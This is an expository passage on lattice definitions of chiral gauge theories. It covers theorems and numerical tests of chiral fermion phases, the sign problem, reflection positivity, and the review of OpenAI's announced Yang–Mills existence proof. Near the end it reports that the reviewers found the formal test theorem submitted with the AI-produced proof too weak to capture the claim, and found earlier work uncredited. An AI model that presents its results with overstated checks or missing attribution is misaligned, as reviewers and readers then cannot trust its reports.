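*Matching lattice and continuum chiral determinants at finite volume* (Liu 2026) supplies both missing pieces for one SU(5) generation on a flat torus of fixed side L, again without Yukawa couplings or instantons. The field no longer has to be weak, as long as the eigenvalues of the Dirac operator stay a fixed distance from zero.

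The response of the weight contains the inverse of 1 + K, where K is the gauge field multiplied by the propagator of a free fermion. The usual series 1 − K + K² − … diverges for strong fields, so Liu stops it after four terms and keeps the exact remainder:

(1 + K)⁻¹ = 1 − K + K² − K³ + K⁴(1 + K)⁻¹.

Together with the small change itself, the first four terms describe fermion loops with one to four propagators, and the remainder describes loops with at least five. These longer loops converge by the same power counting as for Hsu's Yukawa couplings. The remainder therefore becomes independent of the details of the grid as the spacing a shrinks, and only the shorter loops can produce a difference that persists.

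Those short loops don't affect the phase, because anomaly cancellation removes contributions with fewer than five colour matrices, as it does in Craig's proof. The phase thus needs no counterterm. The absolute value needs one, proportional to the Yang–Mills action I = ¼∫F², with coefficient

c = 2 [log(a²μ²)/24π² + 0.01436],

where μ is the scale used to regularise the continuum determinant. After its subtraction, the responses differ by at most a constant times a/L.

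This difference is harmless because c is small and only shifts the coupling. For 32 sites in each direction and μ = 1/L, c is about −0.03. The gauge action is I/g², so the counterterm has the same effect as shifting 1/g² by 0.03, and physicists have to adjust g to match experiment anyway. The shift also depends on how one interpolates the gauge field. For another interpolation, which Hsu introduced for a different purpose, Liu finds the same phases but a logarithmic term at least 5.5 times as large. One should therefore compare two definitions at the same physical coupling, not at the same g in the lattice action.

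Liu also tested the rate of convergence on lattices with 16 to 80 sites in each direction, using hypercharge fields that vary along one axis. For the stronger of the two fields, the continuum value of the phase response is 1.2399. The lattice result is off by 0.127 with 16 sites, 0.032 with 32, 0.0079 with 64 and 0.0051, or 0.4%, with 80. Each doubling of the number of sites cuts the error by a factor of four, so convergence is faster than the theorem guarantees. The ordinary series can't be used for this field because its partial sums jump from 0.28 to −0.37, −0.003, −0.88 and 1.23.

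This calculation leaves out the measure current, because for such smooth fields its contribution shrinks as (a/L)⁶. Smooth fields therefore hardly test the current, which is the hardest part of Craig's construction. The theorem also excludes fields with zero modes and treats each gauge field as given instead of integrating over all of them. Like Craig and Hsu, Liu worked with GPT-6 Astra, which helped develop the proofs along with another model, Kimi K3.1.

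### The 3450 model in two dimensions

For the continuum definitions, the question is whether their phase can be computed accurately. *Numerical tests of chiral fermion weights with η-invariant phases* (Misumi 2026) tests this in a two-dimensional U(1) theory with left-handed fermions of charges 3 and 4 and right-handed fermions of charges 5 and 0. The gauge anomaly cancels because 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². The exact fermion determinant of this "3450 model" is known on a torus, so every numerical result can be checked against it.

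The gauge field is defined on the links of a small lattice, usually 3×3, and a smooth interpolation extends it to the points between them. Misumi calculates the absolute value of the weight with Pauli–Villars regulators. He calculates the phase from the eta-invariant of a three-dimensional Dirac operator, which is the regularised count of its positive eigenvalues minus its negative ones. The operator is defined on a solid torus, made by filling in one of the two circles.

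The most sensitive test uses flat fields, which have no field strength but give a charged particle a phase when it travels around the torus. For charge 1, this phase is the Polyakov loop. Misumi averaged it over a 16×16 grid of flat fields, weighting each by its complex fermion weight.

| Quantity | Exact | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Polyakov loop, first direction | 0.80395 | 0.80422 |
| Polyakov loop, second direction | 0.80395 | 0.80379 |
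| Average phase factor | 0.28480 | 0.28478 |
| Mass acquired by the gauge field, in units of its coupling | 2.82095 | 2.82089 |

Leaving out the phase while keeping the absolute values reduces both Polyakov loops to 0.025, about 3% of the correct value. The mass in the last row comes from the absolute value alone, so it doesn't test the phase.

When the field strength was nonzero, the complex weights were within 0.4% of the exact ones for two weak fields on the 3×3 lattice, and within 0.5% for one field on each of the 4×4 and 6×6 lattices. The errors were 1.3% and 1.9% for two stronger fields.

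With one unit of magnetic flux, the model has 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 zero modes, so Misumi calculated the average of a product of twelve fermion fields. For three smooth fields, the absolute value was correct to within 0.8%. The phase required from the eta-invariant was 0.0018 to 0.0030 radians, and the computed values were 85–94% of it, depending on the settings.

The same set-up shows anomaly cancellation. Changing how the gauge field extends into the third dimension should shift the phases for charges 3, 4 and 5 in proportion to the squared charges, by 17.7, 31.4 and 49.1 thousandths of a radian. The computed shifts were 14.8, 26.4 and 41.4, each about 16% too small, but the sum of the first two minus the third is only −0.16.

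These three fields with flux were smooth from the start. When Misumi reconstructed one of them from the links of a 6×6 lattice, the phase did not settle as the calculation included more fermion modes. It went from 1.58 to 0.85 and then to 1.14 thousandths of a radian, while the required value was 1.58. This gap matters because the path integral includes lattice fields with flux.

### The phase for SU(5) in four dimensions

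A four-dimensional test is harder because the exact determinant is generally unknown. *Numerical tests of 5D APS η-invariant phases for 4D chiral fermions* (Misumi, 2026) therefore uses gauge fields for which the phase can be found in a second way. The fermions are the 15 components of **10** ⊕ **5̄**. The gauge fields are smooth, don't depend on one of the four coordinates, and have a constant component in that direction that commutes with the other components. Summing exactly over momenta in that direction reduces the phase to a rapidly converging sum over the eigenvalues of a three-dimensional Dirac operator.

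For an abelian field inside SU(5), this gives a phase of 0.00148335 radians. The phase is small because much larger contributions nearly cancel. For example, a single component of charge 4 contributes 0.354 radians, and one of charge −3 contributes −0.148. Doubling a weaker version of the field multiplied the phase by 33.4, close to the factor of 2⁵ = 32 expected if the first surviving term is fifth order in the gauge field.

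The eta-invariant in five dimensions should give the same number. Misumi computed it for two ways of extending the field into the fifth dimension, one of which switches the field off and on again. Both results agreed with the four-dimensional value to within 0.03%. For a finite matrix, the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones is always an integer, so one has to take the number of modes to infinity before removing the damping from the sum of signs.

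Nonabelian fields were harder. For a field that involves all the directions of an SU(4) subgroup and is constant along the fifth dimension, the two phases agreed to within 0.5% at every damping tested. For an SU(2) field that varies along the fifth dimension, the difference fell to about 1.3% at the weakest damping, but Misumi found no stable way to extrapolate to zero damping.

Both sets of tests support Witten's phase formula and Hsu's definition, which gives the same relative phases. Neither set uses overlap fermions or the measure current, so they do not test Craig's measure. The four-dimensional tests also start from continuum fields, so they do not involve lattice links. Both sets bear on Craig's measure only through Liu's theorem, for smooth fields and in the limit of small lattice spacing. The direct numerical test of Craig's method is still his own calculation for SU(5) in two dimensions.

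### Evaluating the phase with second-order operators

A computer has to replace derivatives with differences, which could bring the doublers back. Witten avoids this by working with squares of Dirac operators. The square contains a second derivative, whose lattice version multiplies a wave of momentum p by (2 − 2cos ap)/a². This factor is zero at p = 0 but equals 4/a² at p = π/a, where the symmetric first difference has its unwanted zero. The absolute value of the fermion weight follows directly from the eigenvalues of such a square. For the phase, one finds the eigenvectors ψ of the squared five-dimensional operator 𝒟² and uses the sign of (ψ, 𝒟ψ) to tell whether each belongs to a positive or negative eigenvalue of 𝒟.

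This recipe needs the boundary condition of Atiyah, Patodi and Singer, which is nonlocal because imposing it at one point requires knowing the eigenvectors of the Dirac operator on the whole boundary. The chiral fermion in Witten's derivation arises from a simpler, local condition that sets half of the spin components to zero at each boundary point. *Second-order formulation of chiral fermions with a local boundary condition* (Yonekura, 2026) shows how to calculate with that condition directly.

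The first-order operator may not have enough eigenvectors to define a product of eigenvalues. In one dimension, for instance, the operator is i d/dτ on an interval, and the local condition constrains the function only at the left end, where it must vanish. The solutions of the eigenvalue equation are multiples of e^(−iλτ), which is never zero, so the operator has no eigenvectors and there are no eigenvalues to multiply.

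Yonekura starts from the ratio of the physical fermion, with mass m < 0, to a regulator with mass M > 0, and multiplies top and bottom by the same factor:

(𝒟 + im)/(𝒟 + iM) = (𝒟 + im)(𝒟 + iM)† / (𝒟 + iM)(𝒟 + iM)†.

The new denominator is positive and has a complete set of eigenvectors, in which one can expand the fields. Because it is positive, its determinant has no phase, and the whole phase comes from the numerator. With 𝒟 = iD̸, where D̸ is the ordinary Dirac operator in five dimensions, the numerator equals

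(M − m) [D̸ + 𝒟²/(M − m) + mM/(M − m)].

On a lattice, the middle term becomes Wilson's term, so his remedy for doublers does not have to be added by hand. The last term is the negative mass that produces the chiral fermion on the boundary.

One could then compute the phase from the determinant of a single finite matrix instead of adding up the signs of many eigenvalues. For 15 colour components and 8 sites in each of five directions, the matrix has about two million rows, though nearly all its entries are zero. Yonekura's formulation is equivalent to the original one in the continuum. He expects the lattice version to give the correct phase in the limit of small spacing and large masses, but has not proved it. Misumi suggests using the four-dimensional phases as a numerical test.

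Craig's phase is also hard to compute because it involves an infinite sum over refinements of the lattice, and the matrices grow quickly with each refinement. For a lattice with 8 sites in each direction, two refinements increase them from 246,000 rows to 1.6 billion. Hsu notes that a practical algorithm has not yet been demonstrated, although methods for finite overlap matrices are much more developed than those for continuum fermions. Craig's abstract describes how the measure is constructed but does not mention simulation.

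### Why complex weights prevent simulation

Even a fast method for computing the phase would not make simulation possible. The random sampling used in lattice QCD, known as the Monte Carlo method, treats the weights as probabilities, which cannot be negative or complex. The standard way around this is to draw fields according to the absolute value |W| and to include the phase θ in the averages:

⟨O⟩ = ⟨O e^(iθ)⟩ / ⟨e^(iθ)⟩,

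where O is the quantity of interest and both averages on the right use |W|.

The problem is the denominator. Suppose a small region has ten equally likely gauge fields, six with phase +1 and four with phase −1. The phases add up to 2, so their average is 0.2. Two such independent regions have 100 combinations, 52 with phase +1 and 48 with phase −1, so the average is 0.04. With k regions, the average is 0.2^k.

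A sample of n fields determines this average with an error of roughly 1/√n. Knowing the average for k regions to 10% requires an error of 0.1 × 0.2^k, and therefore about 100 × 25^k fields. One region needs 2,500 fields, two need 62,500, four need 39 million and eight need 15 trillion. The number of fields needed grows exponentially with the volume of spacetime because the average shrinks exponentially.

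Lattice theorists call this the sign problem. It also occurs in the theory of the strong force, where it prevents direct simulations of dense nuclear matter. *Lattice field theories with a sign problem* (2026) attributes the problem to poor overlap between the theories with and without the phase, meaning that the fields that are typical when the phase is ignored differ from those that matter when it is included.

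In the 3450 model the average phase factor is 0.285, so about 1,200 independent fields would determine it to 10%. That number is manageable, but the model is unusually simple. Without magnetic flux, the phase of its exact weight depends on only two numbers, the phases a particle acquires going around the torus. According to Misumi, the model also has equivalent formulations with no sign problem. No such reformulation is known for the Standard Model, and none of these papers measures its average phase factor on a four-dimensional lattice.

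Witten writes that, on a finite lattice, a computer could in principle fill in the gauge field and calculate the fermion weight to any accuracy, and so calculate the whole path integral. But with known methods, he writes, this may be "impracticably slow". Even a lattice with two sites in each direction has 64 links, and a Standard Model link takes 12 numbers to specify, which makes 768 variables. Trying every combination of ten values per variable would require 10⁷⁶⁸ evaluations of the fermion weight.

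Methods that do not sample at random can avoid the sign problem in simpler theories. Tensor networks, for example, break a large sum into small arrays of numbers and combine these step by step, so the terms need not be positive. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026) reports that tensor networks work very efficiently for abelian chiral theories with one dimension of space and one of time. According to its introduction, nobody had previously simulated any chiral gauge theory on a lattice with exact gauge invariance. The method does not cover nonabelian forces or three dimensions of space, and the Standard Model has both.

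## Reflection positivity and the continuum limit

A gauge-invariant fermion measure makes the Standard Model's path integral on a finite lattice a definite number. A physical theory must also describe quantum states that evolve in real time with positive probabilities, and its predictions must approach definite values as the lattice spacing goes to zero. Craig lists both requirements among the open problems in his conclusions. According to Newsroom America, he now thinks a lot about whether the first requirement holds at finite lattice spacing.

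### Positive probabilities from a Euclidean sum

No quantum states appear in a Euclidean path integral. To recover them, choose a quantity F that depends only on the fields at positive times. Its mirror image ΘF is the complex conjugate of the same quantity, built from the fields at the corresponding negative times. Reflection positivity is the condition

⟨(ΘF) F⟩ ≥ 0 for every F.

Each F stands for a way of preparing a quantum state, and the average is the squared length of that state. Probabilities in quantum mechanics come from squared lengths, so a negative value would mean a negative probability.

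The smallest example has two times and one variable at each, s and s′, which can be +1 or −1. Let the weight be e^(βss′). For F = s′, the mirror image is s, and the sum over all four combinations is

Σ s s′ e^(βss′) = 2e^β − 2e^(−β).

This has the same sign as β, although all four weights are positive in both cases. The weights form a 2×2 transfer matrix T, which carries a state forward by one time step of length a. For β = 0.5 its eigenvalues are 2.26 and 1.04. Each eigenvalue corresponds to e^(−aE) for a state of energy E, so the two energies differ by log(2.26/1.04)/a ≈ 0.77/a. For β = −0.5 the second eigenvalue is −1.04, which does not correspond to any real energy because e^(−aE) is positive for every real E.

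Reflection positivity can hold even when the weights are complex. Suppose the weight is 1 when s and s′ agree, i/2 for one of the unequal pairs and −i/2 for the other. Swapping the two times then conjugates the weight, and the matrix has positive eigenvalues, 1.5 and 0.5. The fermion integral of a chiral theory has the same symmetry, because reflecting the gauge field reverses the integral's phase. This symmetry makes the squared lengths real, but they could still be negative.

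### Admissibility and couplings across the plane

For Wilson's gauge action, a short argument proves reflection positivity. Let the plane of reflection pass through a layer of sites. Every plaquette then lies to the right of the plane, to the left of it or within it, so the action is a sum of three parts. If one holds the links within the plane fixed, the integrals over the two sides are complex conjugates of each other, and

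⟨(ΘF) F⟩ ∝ ∫ dU₀ e^(−S₀) |∫ dU₊ e^(−S₊) F|² ≥ 0.

Here U₀ and S₀ belong to the plane, and U₊ and S₊ to the right-hand side. An admissibility rule applied to each plaquette separately also splits into three parts and does not break reflection positivity.

This version of the condition, called site reflection, is the weaker of two. In the example with β = −0.5, adding a third variable on the plane makes the sum positive, because two steps of T separate the mirror images and T² has no negative eigenvalues. To show that a single step is also positive, one has to put the plane halfway between two layers of sites, and there admissibility causes trouble. For a U(1) link, the plaquettes that cross the plane give a transfer matrix whose entries depend only on the angle θ between the link's values at the two times. Its eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the weight. For Wilson's weight they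 are all positive. For a sharp cutoff, which is 1 for |θ| < ε and 0 otherwise, they are

2 sin(nε)/n,

which is negative for every n between π/ε and 2π/ε. With ε = 0.03, the first negative one is n = 105. The lattice theorist Michael Creutz drew attention to the conflict between admissibility and positivity in 2004. The shape of the cutoff matters: a weight that falls linearly from 1 at θ = 0 to 0 at |θ| = ε has no negative coefficients.

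Craig's fermions are a harder problem because the overlap operator and the measure current both couple fields on opposite sides of the reflection plane. These couplings decay exponentially with distance, but that is not enough for a proof. A simple example has spins s₋, s₀, s₊ = ±1 at three successive times, with the weight e^(β(s₋s₀ + s₀s₊)) and an extra factor e^(κs₋s₊) that couples the two outer spins directly. For F = s₊e^(−βs₀s₊), the weighted sum of F times its reflection is 4(e^κ − e^(−κ)), which is negative for any negative κ, however small. One therefore has to show that the couplings across the plane have the right signs as well as small sizes. Yoshio Kikukawa and Kouta Usui did this for free overlap fermions in 2010. With gauge fields, the couplings depend on the links, and Craig's phase adds more couplings.

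A violation of reflection positivity at finite lattice spacing a would not necessarily invalidate the theory. Lattice theorists routinely use gluon actions with 1×2 rectangles, which break positivity at energies near 1/a, and expect it to return as a goes to zero. But Craig's lattice theory would then not define ordinary quantum mechanics by itself, and the case for his candidate would rest entirely on a continuum limit that no one has controlled.

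### Hsu's positivity theorem

Continuum fermions make the problem easier because the ordinary Dirac operator contains only a first derivative, so it connects each point only to its immediate surroundings. One can therefore cut the fermion integral at the plane, provided that the gauge field on each side depends only on the links on that side and in the plane. Craig's reconstructed connection does not meet this condition, because sites up to 13/8 lattice spacings away in each direction contribute to the field at a point. Just to the right of the plane, the field therefore depends on links to the left.

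Hsu proves site-reflection positivity for a modified reconstruction, which keeps the continuum fermions and the topology of the gauge field. He also chooses a plaquette cutoff that has the same value for a plaquette and its inverse, so reflection leaves it unchanged. The theorem assumes that the Yukawa couplings and the theta angle are zero.

The second assumption is mild by itself, because without Yukawa couplings the fermions are massless and one can absorb a theta angle into the phases of their fields. The first assumption is restrictive because it removes the masses of the quarks and charged leptons, and Hsu lists positivity with nonzero Yukawa couplings as an open problem. He also has not proved that his modified reconstruction has the same continuum limit as Craig's original one. The theorem shows that a chiral gauge theory with filled-in lattice fields can satisfy reflection positivity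 exactly at finite spacing, but it remains an open question whether Craig's overlap measure does.

### Taking the spacing to zero

A computer evaluates the path integral using dimensionless quantities, such as the proton's mass times the lattice spacing, so the spacing does not appear as a separate number that one can set to zero. If a lattice QCD calculation gives 0.48 for this product, comparison with the measured mass shows that the spacing is about 0.1 femtometres, or 10⁻¹⁶ metres. To make the lattice finer, one changes the coupling g in the action until the product is smaller. In the continuum limit the product goes to zero, while ratios of masses and other physical quantities approach fixed values.

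For the strong force, g must shrink along with the spacing. To a first approximation,

8π²/g² = b log(1/(aΛ)),

where Λ is a fixed energy of a few hundred MeV and b = 9, as in the earlier formula for the proton's mass. Halving the spacing raises 1/g² by about 0.08. This weakening of the force at short distances is asymptotic freedom, for which David Gross, David Politzer and Frank Wilczek received the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics.

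A mathematical definition of the continuum theory requires a proof, not just a plausible extrapolation, that all the averages over fields converge and that their limits satisfy reflection positivity and the symmetries of continuous space, including rotations that are not symmetries of the grid. Liu's and Hsu's theorems about chiral fermions do not prove this. Hsu does show that every topological type of Standard Model gauge field appears once the lattice is fine enough, so the filled-in fields leave out no sector in the limit.

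### When admissibility stops mattering

Excluding the inadmissible gauge fields should have no effect in a continuum limit, because asymptotic freedom eventually makes g, the typical distance of a plaquette from the identity, much smaller than any fixed limit ε. Witten credits this argument to Lüscher.

Under Neuberger's bound, ε is about 0.048, and by the formula above, g falls to 0.048 only when the lattice spacing is about 10^1650 times smaller than a proton. No computer will ever simulate a lattice that fine, but it can still be used in a proof.

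The argument is also not a proof. The chance that a particular plaquette exceeds the limit falls roughly as e^(−ε²/g²), but the number of plaquettes in a box of fixed size grows as 1/a⁴, or e^(35/g²). Since ε² is far below 35, the number of plaquettes that exceed the limit in Wilson's unrestricted theory increases as the lattice gets finer, even though their fraction falls. The admissible theory is therefore a different lattice theory from Wilson's. Excluding rare, isolated defects at the scale of the spacing is expected to shift only the couplings, as many other changes to a lattice action do.

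### The growing hypercharge coupling

For the Standard Model the argument fails, because one of its three couplings becomes stronger at short distances. Charged matter screens a charge, so a probe that comes closer sees more of it. Gluons and the particles of the weak force carry charges of their own and have the opposite effect, which wins for SU(3) and SU(2). The hypercharge particle carries no hypercharge, so only screening remains. With one Higgs doublet and three generations, the coupling g′ at energy μ follows

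8π²/g′²(μ) = 8π²/g′²(μ₀) − (41/6) log(μ/μ₀).

At the mass of the Z particle, 91 GeV, g′ is about 0.36 and the first term on the right is about 618. The right-hand side reaches zero, and g′ becomes infinite, when μ is e^90 times larger, around 10⁴¹ GeV. The approximation breaks down before that point. 10⁴¹ GeV is far above 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum gravity should become important, so the problem doesn't affect experiments.

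It does affect the definition of the theory. If the coupling at the lattice scale stays finite as the spacing goes to zero, the formula implies that the hypercharge coupling at ordinary distances goes to zero. Physicists expect the same outcome for the Higgs field's self-interaction. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that the simplest four-dimensional scalar theory becomes free in its continuum limit. 智东西's *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026), a report on Craig's guest post, accordingly calls it unclear whether the full interacting Standard Model is mathematically well defined in continuous spacetime.

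Admissibility adds a difficulty at any lattice spacing. For a free U(1) field with Wilson's action, the typical plaquette angle is g′/√2 for a particle with the positron's hypercharge. At the measured coupling this is about 0.25, five times Neuberger's limit. To keep all the plaquettes below the limit, the coupling at the lattice scale would have to be below about 0.07, and screening would make it weaker still at longer distances. So with an action of Wilson's type and a limit this strict, the lattice theory could not reproduce the measured strength of hypercharge. The estimate is rough, but a factor of five is large, and Craig's present estimates require a much smaller ε. A better bound could avoid the problem. So could an action that keeps the gauge field smooth over many lattice spacings, although the extra derivative terms in such actions tend to violate reflection positivity.

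### Embedding the theory in a larger group

Hypercharge can become asymptotically free if it is part of a nonabelian group. In Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow's 1974 SU(5) theory, the gauge field has 24 components. Twelve belong to the Standard Model, and the other twelve carry hypercharge, colour and weak charge. At energies above their masses, these extra particles add the opposite effect that hypercharge lacks on its own. A single coupling then describes all three forces, and it shrinks at short distances, with b = 40/3 in the simplest version. The extra particles would appear at around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ GeV, far below the energy at which the hypercharge coupling would become large. Below their masses, the theory looks like the Standard Model with its measured hypercharge coupling. At the lattice scale, the single coupling can be as small as admissibility requires.

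Craig's use of SU(5) does not stop the hypercharge coupling from growing at short distances, because his path integral runs only over Standard Model links and so leaves out the extra particles of an SU(5) theory. His measure would work for the fermions of a true SU(5) theory, whose path integral runs over all the SU(5) links. But that theory also needs additional Higgs fields to make the extra particles heavy, and the self-interactions of these fields must behave well at short distances too.

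It would also be a different theory of nature. The extra particles can turn quarks into leptons, which makes protons decay. Experiments have found no such decay, and the simplest SU(5) model predicts a proton lifetime too short to fit their results. Physicists call a theory of this kind a completion of the Standard Model, meaning that it agrees with the Standard Model at energies experiments can reach and remains well behaved at all higher energies.

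### OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists

On 26 October 2026, less than three weeks after Craig submitted his preprint, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory of a nonabelian gauge field without matter, in four-dimensional continuous spacetime. Craig calls this proof the missing piece of the puzzle, according to Newsroom America. It covers gauge fields in the continuum limit, but not the fermions that his measure handles at finite lattice spacing.

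Here, a theory "exists" if the exact theory satisfies a consistent set of axioms. 4gravitons (2026) explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* that physicists had long used Yang-Mills theory with well-tested approximations and simulations, but no one had shown that it exists in this sense. One such set of axioms, from Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader, has reflection positivity as a central condition. Even simple cases take a lot of work. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (March 2026) used Lean to verify that a free field, whose particles do not interact, satisfies a related set of axioms due to James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe.

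The proof leaves out the mass gap, the second half of the Millennium Prize problem. A theory has a mass gap if every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed positive energy. In the two-time example, the gap was the difference between the two energies, 0.77/a. For Yang–Mills theory, one would have to show that the gap stays above zero in physical units as the lattice spacing goes to zero and the volume goes to infinity. A theory can exist without a gap, as the theory of free photons does, because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. Simulations leave little doubt that Yang–Mills theory has a gap, since they put the lightest particle made only of gluons at about 1.7 GeV, nearly twice the mass of the proton.

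张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, describes the announced result as a construction of interacting four-dimensional theories with gauge fields and fermions, including QCD and a unified completion of the Standard Model, with Yang–Mills existence as a subproblem. 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) describes the completion as a grand unified theory that covers the Standard Model at very small distances. A proof would aim at a completion instead of the Standard Model itself because the hypercharge coupling grows.

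### The committee's review

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the models' manuscripts as "raw research data" and introduces outside experts, called shepherds, to organise how the manuscripts are interpreted. For the physics result, OpenAI approached David Gross, a permanent member of KITP, where Craig also works. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, Gross chairs the group. Its other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe helped to found rigorous quantum field theory, and according to 4gravitons, Douglas has followed progress on the Yang–Mills problem for twenty years.

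The committee at first withheld the proof while checking it. This annoyed many researchers, some of whom were working on the same problem. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had put their unfinished attempt online. In their second statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones and hoped to release the code the following week. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the 1,147-page written version would have to wait. On 9 November, the committee announced that it would release the Lean proof the next day. Lausson (2026) noted in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that part of the material was still missing.

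The comparison turned up a problem. In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. They don't specify what was missing. A theorem that required only some theory satisfying the axioms, for example, would be far too weak, since a free field satisfies them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the construction was sound even though the original theorem did not capture everything it achieved. The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

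These findings convinced the committee that a short, fixed delay before publication is useful. But its members thought the physics community should set such a policy, preferably through a professional society, and decided not to hold anything back in the meantime. On 25 November they released all the remaining OpenAI material they had, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they already knew of. They had also received several other submissions on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, which they plan to review as time permits. As of 5 December, the committee does not appear to have issued a further statement or an assessment of the remaining items.

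Neither the committee's statements of 3 and 25 November nor 张's account mentions Craig's measure. The parts on Yang–Mills theory and QCD do not need it, because neither theory has a chiral fermion phase to fix. According to 张, the models produced these two proofs on 9 and 18 September, before Craig posted his preprint. Completing the Standard Model is different, because a grand unified theory with chiral fermions needs a rule for their phase. That rule could come from Craig's refinement, the eta-invariant or another construction. With any of these rules, the proof must also control the average over gauge fields, with complex fermion weights, as the lattice spacing goes to zero.
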